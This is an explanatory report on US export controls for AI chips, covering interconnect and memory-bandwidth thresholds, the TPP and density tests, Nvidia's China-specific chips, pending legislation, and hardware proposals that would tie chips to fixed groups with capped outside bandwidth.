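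The engineering effort was considerable, but DeepSeek did not say how much it cost. Its total of $5.576 million for V3 covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, which include most of this work. The engineers built their own training framework from scratch and tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, before relying on it for V3. DeepSeek also designed a logarithmic number format to compress the traffic further. The format was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats in tests, but DeepSeek dropped it because converting the numbers could add 50 to 100 per cent overhead to communication.

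Software that compensates for slower links has to be written only once, whereas a slower chip is a disadvantage on every run. DeepSeek has since released its expert-communication library, DeepEP, as open source, so other developers with H800s can avoid much of that work. A limit on link speed probably hinders developers most in its first year or two, before such tools exist.

### What a stricter limit would have done

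DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that cutting NVLink speed by slightly more than half does not prevent a skilled developer from training a strong model. But the training run avoided NVLink and depended heavily on the link that Nvidia had not slowed, so some readers go too far when they conclude that limits on links do not work at all.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how heavily. In each of V3's 58 layers with experts, a token's 7,168 values go out to up to four servers at one byte each and return at two bytes each. The backward pass repeats the exchange, bringing the total to about 10 megabytes per token. A step covers 63 million tokens, so each of the 2,048 chips sends up to 300 gigabytes over InfiniBand per step. At 40 GB/s, that takes almost 8 seconds, which DualPipe can hide behind computation in a 20-second step. DeepSeek's own one-to-one ratio of computation to communication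 suggests an even tighter fit. At a tenth of that speed, the traffic would take more than a minute, too long to hide behind the computation, and the run would have lasted at least three times as long.

Under such a limit, DeepSeek would have changed V3's design, perhaps by allowing each token fewer servers or choosing a model with less traffic between experts. How well the redesigned model would have performed is unknown, and it can't be determined from a run on chips with fast InfiniBand. The run is even less informative about a fixed set. V3's expert traffic ran among 64 chips, so a pod of 64 could have contained it, while a pod of eight would have pushed nearly all of it onto the slow outside connection.

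The slower links did not determine the size of DeepSeek's cluster either. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains that the network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. DeepSeek does not name the constraints. The end of legal H800 sales in October 2023 is an obvious candidate. Another is the separate control on supercomputers, which had a threshold of 200 petaflops at 32-bit precision. Lenovo Press lists the H200, a full-speed chip of the same generation, at 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second. If the H800 matched that, a densely packed cluster would have counted as a supercomputer at about 3,000 chips.

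## Why the 2023 rule dropped the interconnect threshold

In October 2023 the US government removed link speed from its test for restricted chips, which made the test stricter. Chips with slow links had been exempt, and Nvidia used that exemption for the A800 and H800. After the change, a data-centre chip that reached the arithmetic threshold needed a licence regardless of link speed.

### The bureau's reasons

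In its announcement of 17 October 2023, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the removal of "interconnect bandwidth" to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of how the earlier rule had affected national security. The announcement does not identify the comments or developments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security was more specific in the rule itself, where it said a year of studying the controls had shown that some chips outside them could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It credited open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community for what it had learned that year, but in this passage it named no chips and gave no measurements. CSET connects the finding with the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay below the 2022 thresholds.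 The estimated slowdown of 10 to 30 per cent on the H800 makes the finding plausible.

Under Topic 21 of the same document, the bureau told a commenter that it was keeping the transfer rate, but the revised entry omits it. The reasons above do not explain this discrepancy. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft, or the bureau may have confused 3A090 with the lower tier, 3A991.p, which still covers chips with a transfer rate of 150 GB/s or more. Exporters have to follow the text of the entry, so the mistake had no legal effect. The commenter wanted the condition explained, not removed, so can't be among those who persuaded the bureau to drop it.

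### The replacement test

The new 3A090 uses two numbers. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is a tidied version of the 2022 arithmetic score:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of "multiply-accumulate" computations per second, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on a data sheet. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores, and the highest score across bit lengths still counts. The bit length is now that of the longest input to the multiplication. This settles the earlier ambiguity, so the A100 scores 4,992 rather than twice that.

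The second number is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area covers all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which in practice means manufacturing processes of about 16 nanometres or below. According to CSET, Kendler clarified in November 2023 that the area includes the caches on those dies but not separate memory stacks.

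The two numbers define two levels of control.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The outcome also depends on whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centres. A data-centre chip in 3A090.a needs a full licence, which the bureau would normally refuse for China. A data-centre chip in 3A090.b qualifies for an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter notifies the bureau, and the government decides within 25 days whether the sale can go ahead or needs a licence. Chips not meant for data centres also qualify for the exception if their TPP is 4,800 or more, and 3A090 does not cover them below that level.

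The next table applies the test to four Nvidia chips, using published or widely reported specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result for a sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Full licence |
| H800 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Full licence |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 × 8 = 5,285 | 608.5 | 8.7 | Notification |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No licence under 3A090 |

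The A800 meets both conditions in 3A090.a by a small margin, as the A100 would. The density limit of 5.92 is only 2 per cent below the A100's value, so officials probably derived it from the A100, which had also been the model for the 2022 thresholds.

The RTX 4090's lack of fast links no longer keeps it off the list. Its TPP is high enough to put it there, and only its intended use exempts it from needing a full licence. Link speed still matters indirectly. CSET expects officials and lawyers classifying a chip to look for features specific to data centres, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections.

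### Why density matters

The bureau said it added density because a customer could otherwise buy a larger number of smaller data-centre chips that, "if combined, would be equally powerful as restricted chips".

Suppose a manufacturer divided the H100's design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,956, comfortably below 4,800, and four of them would do the work of one H100. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would still need a full licence. The manufacturer would have to divide the design into ten before each piece fell below 1,600, the lowest TPP in the entry. (Mounting the pieces on one circuit board would not help, because CSET notes that exporters must calculate both numbers for the whole board.)

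A manufacturer can also reduce a chip's density by spreading the same computing power over a larger die. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 needs a die of more than 740 square millimetres to stay under the density limit of 3.2, which is close to the largest die that chip factories normally print. The buyer can still combine many such chips, but each one takes about as much silicon as an H100.

CSET goes further than the bureau in explaining the numbers, though its account is a reconstruction and is worded as one. It suggests that officials wanted to lower the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 because they may have worried about Chinese companies training large models on many weaker chips. A lower threshold alone would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards. On this reading, the density and data-centre criteria are there to avoid covering those products.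 The V100, released in 2017, fits this account well. Its TPP of 2,000 is above 1,600, but its density is only about 2.5, so it needs no licence under 3A090.

The bureau's reasoning about density implies that the links between many small chips are good enough to make them "equally powerful" once combined. The bureau had apparently stopped relying on a modest reduction in link speed to prevent this. It was still considering limits on links, since in the same document it asked for technical proposals that would tie restricted chips to small groups.

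### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99 per cent of the US industry by revenue, objected to the density limit. It pointed out that the bureau itself treats chips with a TPP below 4,800 as less powerful, and saw no "national-security-based or other logical reason" why a density of 5.92 or more should deny such chips the notification procedure. The association has a point about any single chip, but it doesn't answer the bureau's argument about what a buyer can do with many of them.

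It also wanted a definition of "datacenter", preferably with technical parameters, because so much now depended on the word. It asked the bureau to exempt mass-market chips sold from stock to the general public, because controls on such sales are hard to enforce. It considered the notification procedure effectively a new licence requirement. The bureau expected exporters to file 3,000 notifications a year, compared with 200 licence applications resulting from the revised requirements.

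The association's broader warning was that extending controls to weaker chips would leave a larger market to Chinese suppliers and so give them more reason to invest. China accounted for 35 per cent of US chip sales in 2022. The association represents companies that lose sales under the controls, and its comments include no estimate of how much faster Chinese chips would improve.

### The H20 keeps its fast links

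Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, reversed the H800's compromise. It has only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it keeps the full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. Its memory is also larger and faster than the H100's.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion 16-bit operations per second | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| NVLink, two-way (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 |
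| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Operations per byte sent over NVLink | 2,200 | 4,900 | 330 |

The 2022 rule would also have allowed the H20, because it restricted only chips that met both the arithmetic and interconnect thresholds, and the H20's arithmetic score was far below 4,800. After October 2023, slowing a chip's links no longer helped Nvidia avoid the restrictions, so it cut the H20's arithmetic score to 1.3 per cent below the limit of 2,400 and left the link speed unchanged.

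The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training. Matching the arithmetic throughput of the 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3 405B would take about 110,000 H20s. The H20's fast links would make it easier to split a model across the chips in a server, but they would not make up for its lower throughput.

During inference, when a model produces text for a few users at a time, the chip has to read the parameters from memory for every new token, and this often takes longer than the calculation. Eight chips holding Llama 3 405B at one byte per parameter must each read about 51 gigabytes per token, which takes 13 milliseconds on an H20 and 15 on an H100. The 2023 test measured only arithmetic performance and chip area, so it allowed the H20 even though it could beat the H100 at some of this work.

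### Bandwidth returns as a criterion

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors in a filing that the requirement also covered any other chip that achieved the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

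The H20 requirement again made link speed a reason to control a chip, this time one whose arithmetic was too slow for 3A090. It also covered memory bandwidth, which the 2022 rule had left out. The government imposed the requirement by notifying the company directly, without rewriting 3A090. That summer the government changed course and began to approve some H20 sales.

The next published change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), relaxed the rules. From 15 January, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The bureau named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The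 MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s, so both limits are just above the AMD chip's figures.

*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the US research institute IAPS, explains why memory bandwidth is a useful measure. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory. Higher bandwidth helps with training larger models, keeping the chip busy and running mixture-of-experts models.

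The bureau set no comparable limit on interconnect bandwidth. The exporter must declare the bandwidth, and an independent US laboratory must confirm that the chips do not exceed the declared figure, testing samples if it prefers. An H200 with its full 900 GB/s of NVLink qualifies for review, a little over two years after the government blocked the H800, which has the same arithmetic speed and less than half the NVLink speed.

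The 2026 rule finally defines the quantity that the Topic 21 commenter had asked about. It keeps the two-way total from 2022 and specifies that this total includes the connection to the rest of the computer but excludes links to other chips in the same package. The fast links between the two dies of Biren's BR100, whose status was unclear in 2022, would therefore not count. The rule also prevents a manufacturer from hiding memory traffic, because any connection to memory that the exporter leaves out of the interconnect figure must be counted in the memory figure.

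The rule also caps export quantity, but not cluster size. A product's exports to China and Macau, measured in total TPP, may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. A company that had sold 400,000 units at home could therefore apply to export 200,000, about twice as many chips as a frontier developer typically used for training in 2025. The cap would allow all of them to go to one buyer, although the bureau could refuse such an application on other grounds.

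In November 2026 the Commerce Department turned to where chips go. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that a new rule restricts sales involving third-party data centres and requires licences for five more countries.

### The thresholds before Congress

Congress may write a link-speed threshold into law. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Jim Banks, Elizabeth Warren and four other senators introduced on 30 April, would require a licence for "covered" chips going to China and several other countries. It keeps the TPP and density limits of 3A090 and adds a bandwidth test. A data-centre chip would be covered if

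M ≥ 1,400, or I ≥ 1,100, or M + I ≥ 1,700,

where M is its memory bandwidth and I its interconnect bandwidth, both in gigabytes per second. Members of the House had proposed the same interconnect and combined thresholds in the U.S. Congress in December 2025.

The interconnect limit of 1,100 GB/s is generous on its own, since the H100 and the H20 each have 1,028 GB/s from NVLink and PCIe together. The H20 would need a licence because its memory bandwidth is almost three times the memory limit. The combined limit on memory and link bandwidth is most likely to affect links. For example, a new chip with weak arithmetic and 1,300 GB/s of memory bandwidth would need a licence if its links reached 400 GB/s, and its designer could not avoid this by moving bandwidth from the memory to the links.

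Because the conditions are alternatives, slowing the links would not exempt an H800-style chip that exceeds the TPP limit. But the bill tests each chip separately, like every US rule since 2022, and does not limit how many chips a buyer may connect.

For the most powerful chips, the April bill orders the Commerce Department to refuse every licence application. This ban covers chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, very dense chips, and chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reach the TPP and density limits for covered chips. It has no bandwidth test of its own, so a new version of the H20 with the same arithmetic performance and fast links would need a licence but would not be banned.

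In July, a version of the act was added to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The senator's summary describes an 18-month ban on exports of the most advanced chips and a licence requirement for others, but includes no bandwidth figures. The House and Senate then had to agree on a joint text. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach them and that the final text could appear within days. As of 5 December, the bandwidth thresholds were not law, and they may have changed since the April bill.

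## How a chip would be tied to a fixed group

The October 2023 rule that dropped the link-speed threshold also raised the possibility of a different limit on links. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for technical solutions that would stop restricted chips from working "in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train large models with dangerous capabilities. The bureau could then exempt chips with these solutions from 3A090, and computers containing them from the matching entry, 4A090. Nvidia had adapted its chips to US rules by slowing either their links or their arithmetic. Under this exemption, it might have been able to sell China a chip as fast as the H100 in both respects, provided the chip worked at full speed only with a small group of others.

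### The bureau's example and RAND's answer

The request described one possible product, a set of devices that a manufacturer would sell together. The set might include up to 256 AI accelerators, along with the ordinary processors and network cards that serve them. The accelerators would exchange data at high speed within the set, but the set could communicate with the outside at no more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature. The bureau expected this design to allow small- or medium-scale training. Repeating Meta's Llama 3 405B run on a single set of 256 H100s would take almost 12 years.

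Capping only outgoing data could make the product more practical, because the owner could still load a new model or dataset at full speed. The cap would still slow every exchange between groups that train a model together, since each group has to send gradients as well as receive them.

The bureau had not decided to grant an exemption. It asked for specific designs that would be hard to circumvent, and asked how long they would take to reach the market, what they would cost and whether anyone would buy them.

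Kulp and Gonzales took up the request in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper that the US research organisation RAND published in January 2024. Its subtitle repeats the bureau's wording almost exactly. The paper discusses two ways to limit the use of US-designed chips. One is offline licensing, in which a chip stops working after a certain amount of computation unless its owner obtains a new licence. The other is the fixed set, a name later authors have kept. Kulp also worked on the 2025 paper by O'Gara and colleagues, which compares the fixed set with a more flexible design and lists the unresolved engineering questions for both.

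### The case for exempting chips

The alternative is to deny buyers the chips altogether, but Sastry and colleagues call cutting off access to computing power a blunt instrument with many downsides. After the US controls took effect, some buyers turned to smuggled chips, chips below the thresholds or rented computing power abroad. In the longer term, denial gives China a stronger reason to build a supply chain without US involvement, which would reduce US influence over how China uses AI chips. A buyer who can legally obtain good chips in small groups has less reason to do any of this, unless the buyer wants to train a frontier model.

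A limit on grouping could also make export policy more selective. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a group of allied states could sell network-limited chips to countries they would not trust with normal ones. O'Gara and colleagues add that chipmakers might accept such mechanisms in return for more customers. But they expect governments would need extremely high confidence in a mechanism before relaxing existing controls, and would probably keep other safeguards anyway.

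Later US proposals often use the idea to exempt chips from new restrictions, not to lift old ones. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the Commerce Department define hardware features that would exempt exported chips from future controls. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, would leave current controls in place and extend them only to chips without certified security features. One example it gives is selling chips in fixed sets with a bandwidth bottleneck.

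The argument's main weakness is that a fixed set restricts training much more than use. A set of 256 chips is too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, but large enough to run one that somebody else has trained. A buyer with a thousand sets could run a thousand copies. The uses that worried the bureau in 2022, such as military planning and surveillance, would therefore remain possible. An exemption would suit a government that worries mostly about who trains the most capable models, but would be a poor fit for one that wants to limit a rival's total computing power.

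### How the chips would recognise each other

The manufacturer would first decide which devices belong together. The set has to include more than the accelerators, because an accelerator can also send data through its server's central processor (CPU) over the PCIe connection. O'Gara and colleagues warn that if a limit covered only NVLink, this route could still connect the accelerator to other accelerators. It would be slower than NVLink, but possibly fast enough to be useful. This is a good reason to include CPUs and network cards in the set, as the bureau's example does.

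Each device would then receive a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays inside the device and produces signatures that anyone with the matching public key can check. The bureau suggested keeping the private key in a tamperproof "root of trust", a small protected circuit on which the rest of the device's security depends. The manufacturer would also give each device a list of the other members' public keys.

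When two devices connect, one sends the other a random number. The other signs it and returns the signature, which the first checks against its list of public keys. Because the number is different every time, an impostor cannot reuse a recorded signature. An accelerator in a set of 256 needs the keys of 255 others, which take up only about 8 kilobytes at a typical 32 bytes each.

An identity check at start-up is not enough, because the owner could let two chips in the group pass the check and then redirect the cable to a chip outside it. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest encrypting everything a powerful chip sends over its links. Only chips with the right key could read the data, so whoever hands out the keys would decide how many chips can work together. If the chips lacked the hardware for encryption, they could repeat the identity check at random intervals, but that would probably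 be less secure.

### Slowing traffic to the outside

The set still needs an outside connection so the owner can load models and data and so users can send requests and receive answers. Some component must measure this traffic and keep it below the limit.

The limit has to apply to the set as a whole. If each of 256 accelerators could send 1 GB/s to the outside, the set could send 256 GB/s. To keep the whole set to 1 GB/s, the designer could give each accelerator an equal share, about 4 MB/s, or send all outside traffic through one gateway. A gateway makes better use of the allowance, because some chips will have more to send than others. But if the gateway breaks, the whole set loses its outside connection. A gateway also means that an owner who wants to evade the limit has only one device to attack.

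O'Gara and colleagues compare several places where a cluster could enforce such limits. Management software is the easiest option for an owner who wants to comply, and Nvidia's tools already give operators detailed information about a cluster's connections. But the owner controls that software, and it is unclear whether a regulator could rely on it. Data centres also differ in layout and mix equipment from several suppliers, each with its own tools.

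Hardware is harder to alter, but each device can detect only a small part of the cluster. A CPU can detect the connections of its own server, and a network card or switch can detect only the devices attached to it, so none of them can distinguish a cluster of 64 chips from one of 64,000. Encryption reduces this problem because it doesn't require information about the cluster's layout. A chip only has to prevent chips outside the set from reading what it sends.

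### What exists and what is missing

Some of the necessary hardware is already in use. The H100 has dedicated circuits that encrypt its PCIe traffic. Nvidia added them for "confidential computing", which protects a customer's data even from the company that runs the server. O'Gara and colleagues note that NVLink would probably need similar circuits. They would have to be much faster, since an H100 can send 450 GB/s over NVLink and only 64 GB/s over PCIe. Nvidia has since advertised encrypted NVLink connections for Blackwell and Rubin. It has commercial reasons to offer them, because encryption also stops a thief from copying a model by tapping the links.

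Confidential computing, however, serves the owner's interests, and the owner or customer decides which chips may share keys. A fixed set restricts the owner, so manufacturers would have to add a membership list the owner cannot edit and a limit on outside traffic the owner cannot switch off. O'Gara and colleagues also want the chips to check for changes, such as altered firmware (the built-in software that controls a device) or an extra chip in the pod, and to disable themselves if they find any.

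Nvidia's newer products make part of this easier, because the 72 chips in a Rubin rack are already connected in a fast group. The manufacturer would mainly have to restrict the connections leaving the rack. At 200 GB/s per chip, the scale-out network can carry 14,400 GB/s out of the rack, so a limit of 1 GB/s would be a very large cut.

### A permanent group

In the strictest version, the manufacturer sets the group permanently. The chip designer and the companies that assemble servers and racks would have to cooperate, and a regulator would have to approve the design. The buyer would not have to install or report anything.

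*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide mechanism to halt large training runs. It distinguishes limits built into chips from limits on the data centre around them. It predicts that built-in limits will take several years of research and require manufacturers' cooperation, but will be more robust over time. Most chips already in use could not join a permanent group. New firmware might add a membership list to some of them, but firmware alone is a weaker barrier than dedicated circuits.

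A regulator could not change the limit after the sale. If researchers found a way to train large models across many small groups, the regulator could require smaller groups or slower outside connections in new products, but the chips already sold would keep the old limit. The limit on those chips could also become too strict, because a group large enough to run the best models in one year might be too small for their successors.

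### An adjustable cap

O'Gara and colleagues' adjustable cap can limit either the number of connected chips or the total bandwidth between them. Each chip has a secure identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. The chips periodically check the cap, and if the regulator has lowered it, they limit or shut down some of their connections.

A manufacturer could then make one product for all its customers. A regulator might allow an approved developer to connect 20,000 chips and an unknown buyer to connect 64. The chip designer would still have to cooperate, and the regulator would have to issue authorisations as long as the chips were in use. Older chips could take part only if they had secure identities and firmware that could enforce the cap. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question whether the limit can be made remotely adjustable without giving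 moderately skilled attackers an easy way round it.

The exact definition of the cap also matters. Suppose each chip may communicate with at most two others. That sounds severe, but it leaves room for a ring of any size, and a ring is a standard way to combine gradients. Each chip sends data to one neighbour and receives data from the other. With N chips and a gradient of D bytes, each chip sends

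2 × (N − 1)/N × D

bytes in total. This is always less than 2D, whether the ring has ten chips or ten thousand. A larger ring has longer delays, because each piece of data passes through more chips, but the volume per chip hardly grows.

The cap therefore has to count all the chips that are connected directly or through other chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, took this approach when it required companies to report large clusters. It counted machines that fast networking connected "transitively", meaning through any chain of intermediate machines. Chips could apply the same principle by accepting only partners with an identical membership list, signed by the regulator. The cap would then limit the length of the list. The chips on the list would in effect be a fixed set that the regulator could change.

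*Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a tighter form of control, in which two chips may communicate only with the explicit permission of a "governor". Several governors could share this power if the chips required signatures from a minimum number of them. A cluster of 16,384 chips contains about 134 million pairs, so approving each pair separately would be impractical, and a governor would have to approve whole groups at once.

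### External network equipment

A limit can also be built into network equipment outside the chips. The data-centre operator arranges ordinary chips in pods, with fast links inside each pod and special network equipment between pods. This equipment has a physical switch with two positions. One allows normal network speed, and the other slows traffic to a rate that is enough for users' text and the model's answers but far too low for gradients. An inspector can check the switch's position in person or by camera without learning anything about the operator's code, data or models.

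This approach works with chips already in use and requires nothing from the company that designed them. It depends instead on the operator, the network equipment makers and a government that admits inspectors. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention simpler forms, such as requiring slow cables or physically separating the pods. They expect such limits to be relatively quick to introduce, but point out that each site would need continuing oversight.

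The fast position is needed because the slow one is impractical for some routine work. At a speed chosen for text alone, loading a model the size of Llama 3 405B could take weeks. Operators could switch to the fast position briefly, say every two days, to load new models. The pods could also exchange training results during these periods, so an agreement would have to set how often they occur and how long they last. Operators might also need separate limits for incoming and outgoing data. A pod that generates long answers to short questions needs little speed in either direction, but one that generates images or video has to send much more data.

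A limit set by equipment outside the chip is easy to change. The operator can reset the switches, replace the equipment or rearrange the cables to form larger pods. This would help if regulators later decided that large training runs had become safe, but a country leaving an agreement could also restore its large clusters quickly. External equipment therefore suits an agreement between governments that accept inspections and want to be able to withdraw. For exports to a buyer the seller doesn't trust, the limit should be in the chip.

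The table compares the three designs.

| | Permanent group | Adjustable cap | External equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | Chip designer and server assembler | Chip designer and a regulator that issues authorisations | Data-centre operator, equipment maker and inspectors |
| Can existing chips use it? | Mostly not | Only with secure identities and suitable firmware | Yes |
| How the limit changes | Only in new products | By signed authorisation | By resetting switches or rearranging cables |
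| After resale | The limit stays with the chip | The limit stays, but the new owner may need a different one | The chip leaves the limit behind |

### Replacing failed chips

O'Gara and colleagues note that chips and network equipment in large clusters fail often enough to need regular replacement, which is a particular problem for a fixed set. Meta attributed 220 of the 419 interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to faults in GPUs or their main memory. If each of those 220 had required a new chip, about 9 per cent of the 16,384 chips would have needed replacing in a year at that rate. The true share was probably lower, because a restart can clear some faults.

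At that rate, a set of 72 chips would lose six or seven in its first year. If the owner could not replace them, the set would gradually become too small for the work it was bought to do. Software that splits a model evenly over all 72 chips might fail to run after the first loss.

The manufacturer could include spare chips in the set from the beginning. But a spare with the right keys would work like any other chip in the set, so the owner could use it right away instead of leaving it idle. A regulator that wanted to allow 72 active chips and eight spares would in practice be allowing 80 active chips. Replacing the whole set after a few failures would avoid this problem but would be very expensive.

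Another solution is to let the manufacturer or regulator sign a new membership list that removes the dead chip and adds its replacement. All the remaining members would have to adopt the new list together. Otherwise, an owner could report a healthy chip as broken, update only half the set and use the members with the old list as a bridge between the "broken" chip and its replacement. The group would grow with every false report. Chips could prevent this by refusing to connect to chips with a different version of the list. But the set would still not be permanent, because the manufacturer or regulator could change its membership. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether there is a secure way to do this.

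An adjustable cap makes replacement simpler, because a new chip can replace an old one as long as the total stays within the cap. With external equipment, the operator can swap chips as in any other data centre, and an inspector needs to check only the number of chips in each pod.

### Selling used chips

If the group were permanent, a used chip would be useful mainly with the other members, so the owner would have to sell the whole set. A single chip could still work alone, but it would have no other chips to communicate with at high speed. This would lower its resale price and make it harder to salvage working parts from a broken rack. Loose chips would also be less attractive to smugglers, since even a thousand chips from a thousand different sets could not form a fast cluster.

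Under an adjustable cap, permission ought to depend on the owner as well as the chip. If an approved developer with a cap of 20,000 sold its cluster to an unapproved buyer, the regulator would have to learn of the sale and lower the cap. Authorisations that expire after a fixed period would help, because the buyer would soon have to apply for a new one. External equipment gives the weakest protection against resale, because it no longer restricts a chip that leaves the building. The regulator would therefore also have to track sales.

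### A general-purpose guard for each chip

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes hardware called FlexHEG that could enforce many rules, whereas a fixed set enforces only one. Each accelerator and its memory would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, secure processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could read, block or encrypt it. The secure processor could therefore control which other chips the accelerator exchanges data with, under a rule set by the firmware.

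The same device could also limit the total computation in a training run, require safety tests or prevent a model from running on unapproved chips. These rules cover cases that a limit on connections misses. For example, an owner who trains one model across many small groups might stay within a cluster limit, but a limit on total computation could still stop the run if the secure processors kept a joint count of the computation.

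Because the device would be so powerful, it matters who controls its firmware. Petrie and colleagues would make the design open source and require a quorum of authorised parties to sign each update. If five of seven had to sign, any three could block a change. The chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working, so that all of them followed the current rules. The device would not report to anyone without the owner's permission and should be able to work without an internet connection.

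Compulsory updates could let the authorised parties impose ever stricter rules on owners who had already paid for their chips. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that an owner could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a maximum cluster size. This would also let the chips keep working in small groups, instead of shutting down, if the parties could no longer agree on an update.

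FlexHEG requires more of manufacturers than a fixed set does. The secure processor has to keep up with the accelerator's links, and all the parties have to trust its design and the factories that make it. Petrie and colleagues reported work on a demonstration version built from ordinary components for less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. It was not meant to meet all the security requirements, and they expected full development to take several years. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend working on fixed sets in the meantime, since FlexHEG hardware could later enforce the same limit more securely.

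## Choosing the group size and the outside speed limit

Any rule that ties chips to groups, or pods, must set the pod's size and the outside limit, which is the highest speed at which the pod may exchange data with anything beyond it. The pod should be large enough to run a big model efficiently but too small to train one. The outside limit should be high enough to transmit text but too low for gradients. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) found no quantitative analysis of which thresholds would block frontier training while still permitting legitimate high-performance computing. Several studies have since supplied numbers for AI work, but Llama 3 405B is the simplest example.

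### Gradients compared with text

Suppose each pod has 128 H100s, the number Meta used for one copy of the model. With two bytes for each of the gradient's 405 billion values, ordinary data parallelism requires each pod to send and receive 810 GB per step. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so the pod needs

810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s each way.

Inference needs far less. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any of them. Meta measured an input speed of about 5,000 tokens per second on 16 H100s, which would be 40,000 on 128. The pod therefore takes in

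40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second, or 85 KB/s.

Writing answers is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 chips, so the pod sends out only 17 KB/s. As a rough check on these figures, each pod in Meta's training run read 131,072 tokens of training text per step, or 45 KB/s.

Gradients thus need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as text, but developers can narrow that gap, and with it the room for a limit, by reducing gradient traffic. Pods could exchange results after every 100 steps instead of every step, and compress the data 100-fold. Experiments, mostly with much smaller models, suggest that each saving is possible on its own. If both worked together, the pod would send 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s.

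A limit of 1 megabit per second (125 KB/s) is about one and a half times the speed needed for text and about a hundredth of the speed needed for the improved training method. Each 8.1 GB exchange would take 18 hours, after only ten minutes of computation. A run of a million steps has 10,000 exchanges, so it would last about 20 years, compared with about ten weeks at 6.2 seconds per step.

The US export bureau's example of 1 GB/s is 8,000 times looser. It would still be strict enough against ordinary data parallelism, because each gradient would take 13.5 minutes to send. But the improved method needs only 1/76 of that speed, so the limit would not slow it.

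### Loading the model

At 125 KB/s, copying Llama's 810 GB of parameters into the pod would take 75 days, so the pod would need regular periods of faster transfer for loading. A single 400 Gb/s connection could copy the parameters in 16 seconds.

If pods also used a fast period every 48 hours to exchange training results, each could train separately for about 28,000 steps in between. That is 280 times the interval assumed above, and training might suffer badly. Speeding up only incoming data would rule out such exchanges. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) suggest in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that the model first go to a server the inspector trusts, which would check the parameters before passing them on.

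### A check on pipeline parallelism

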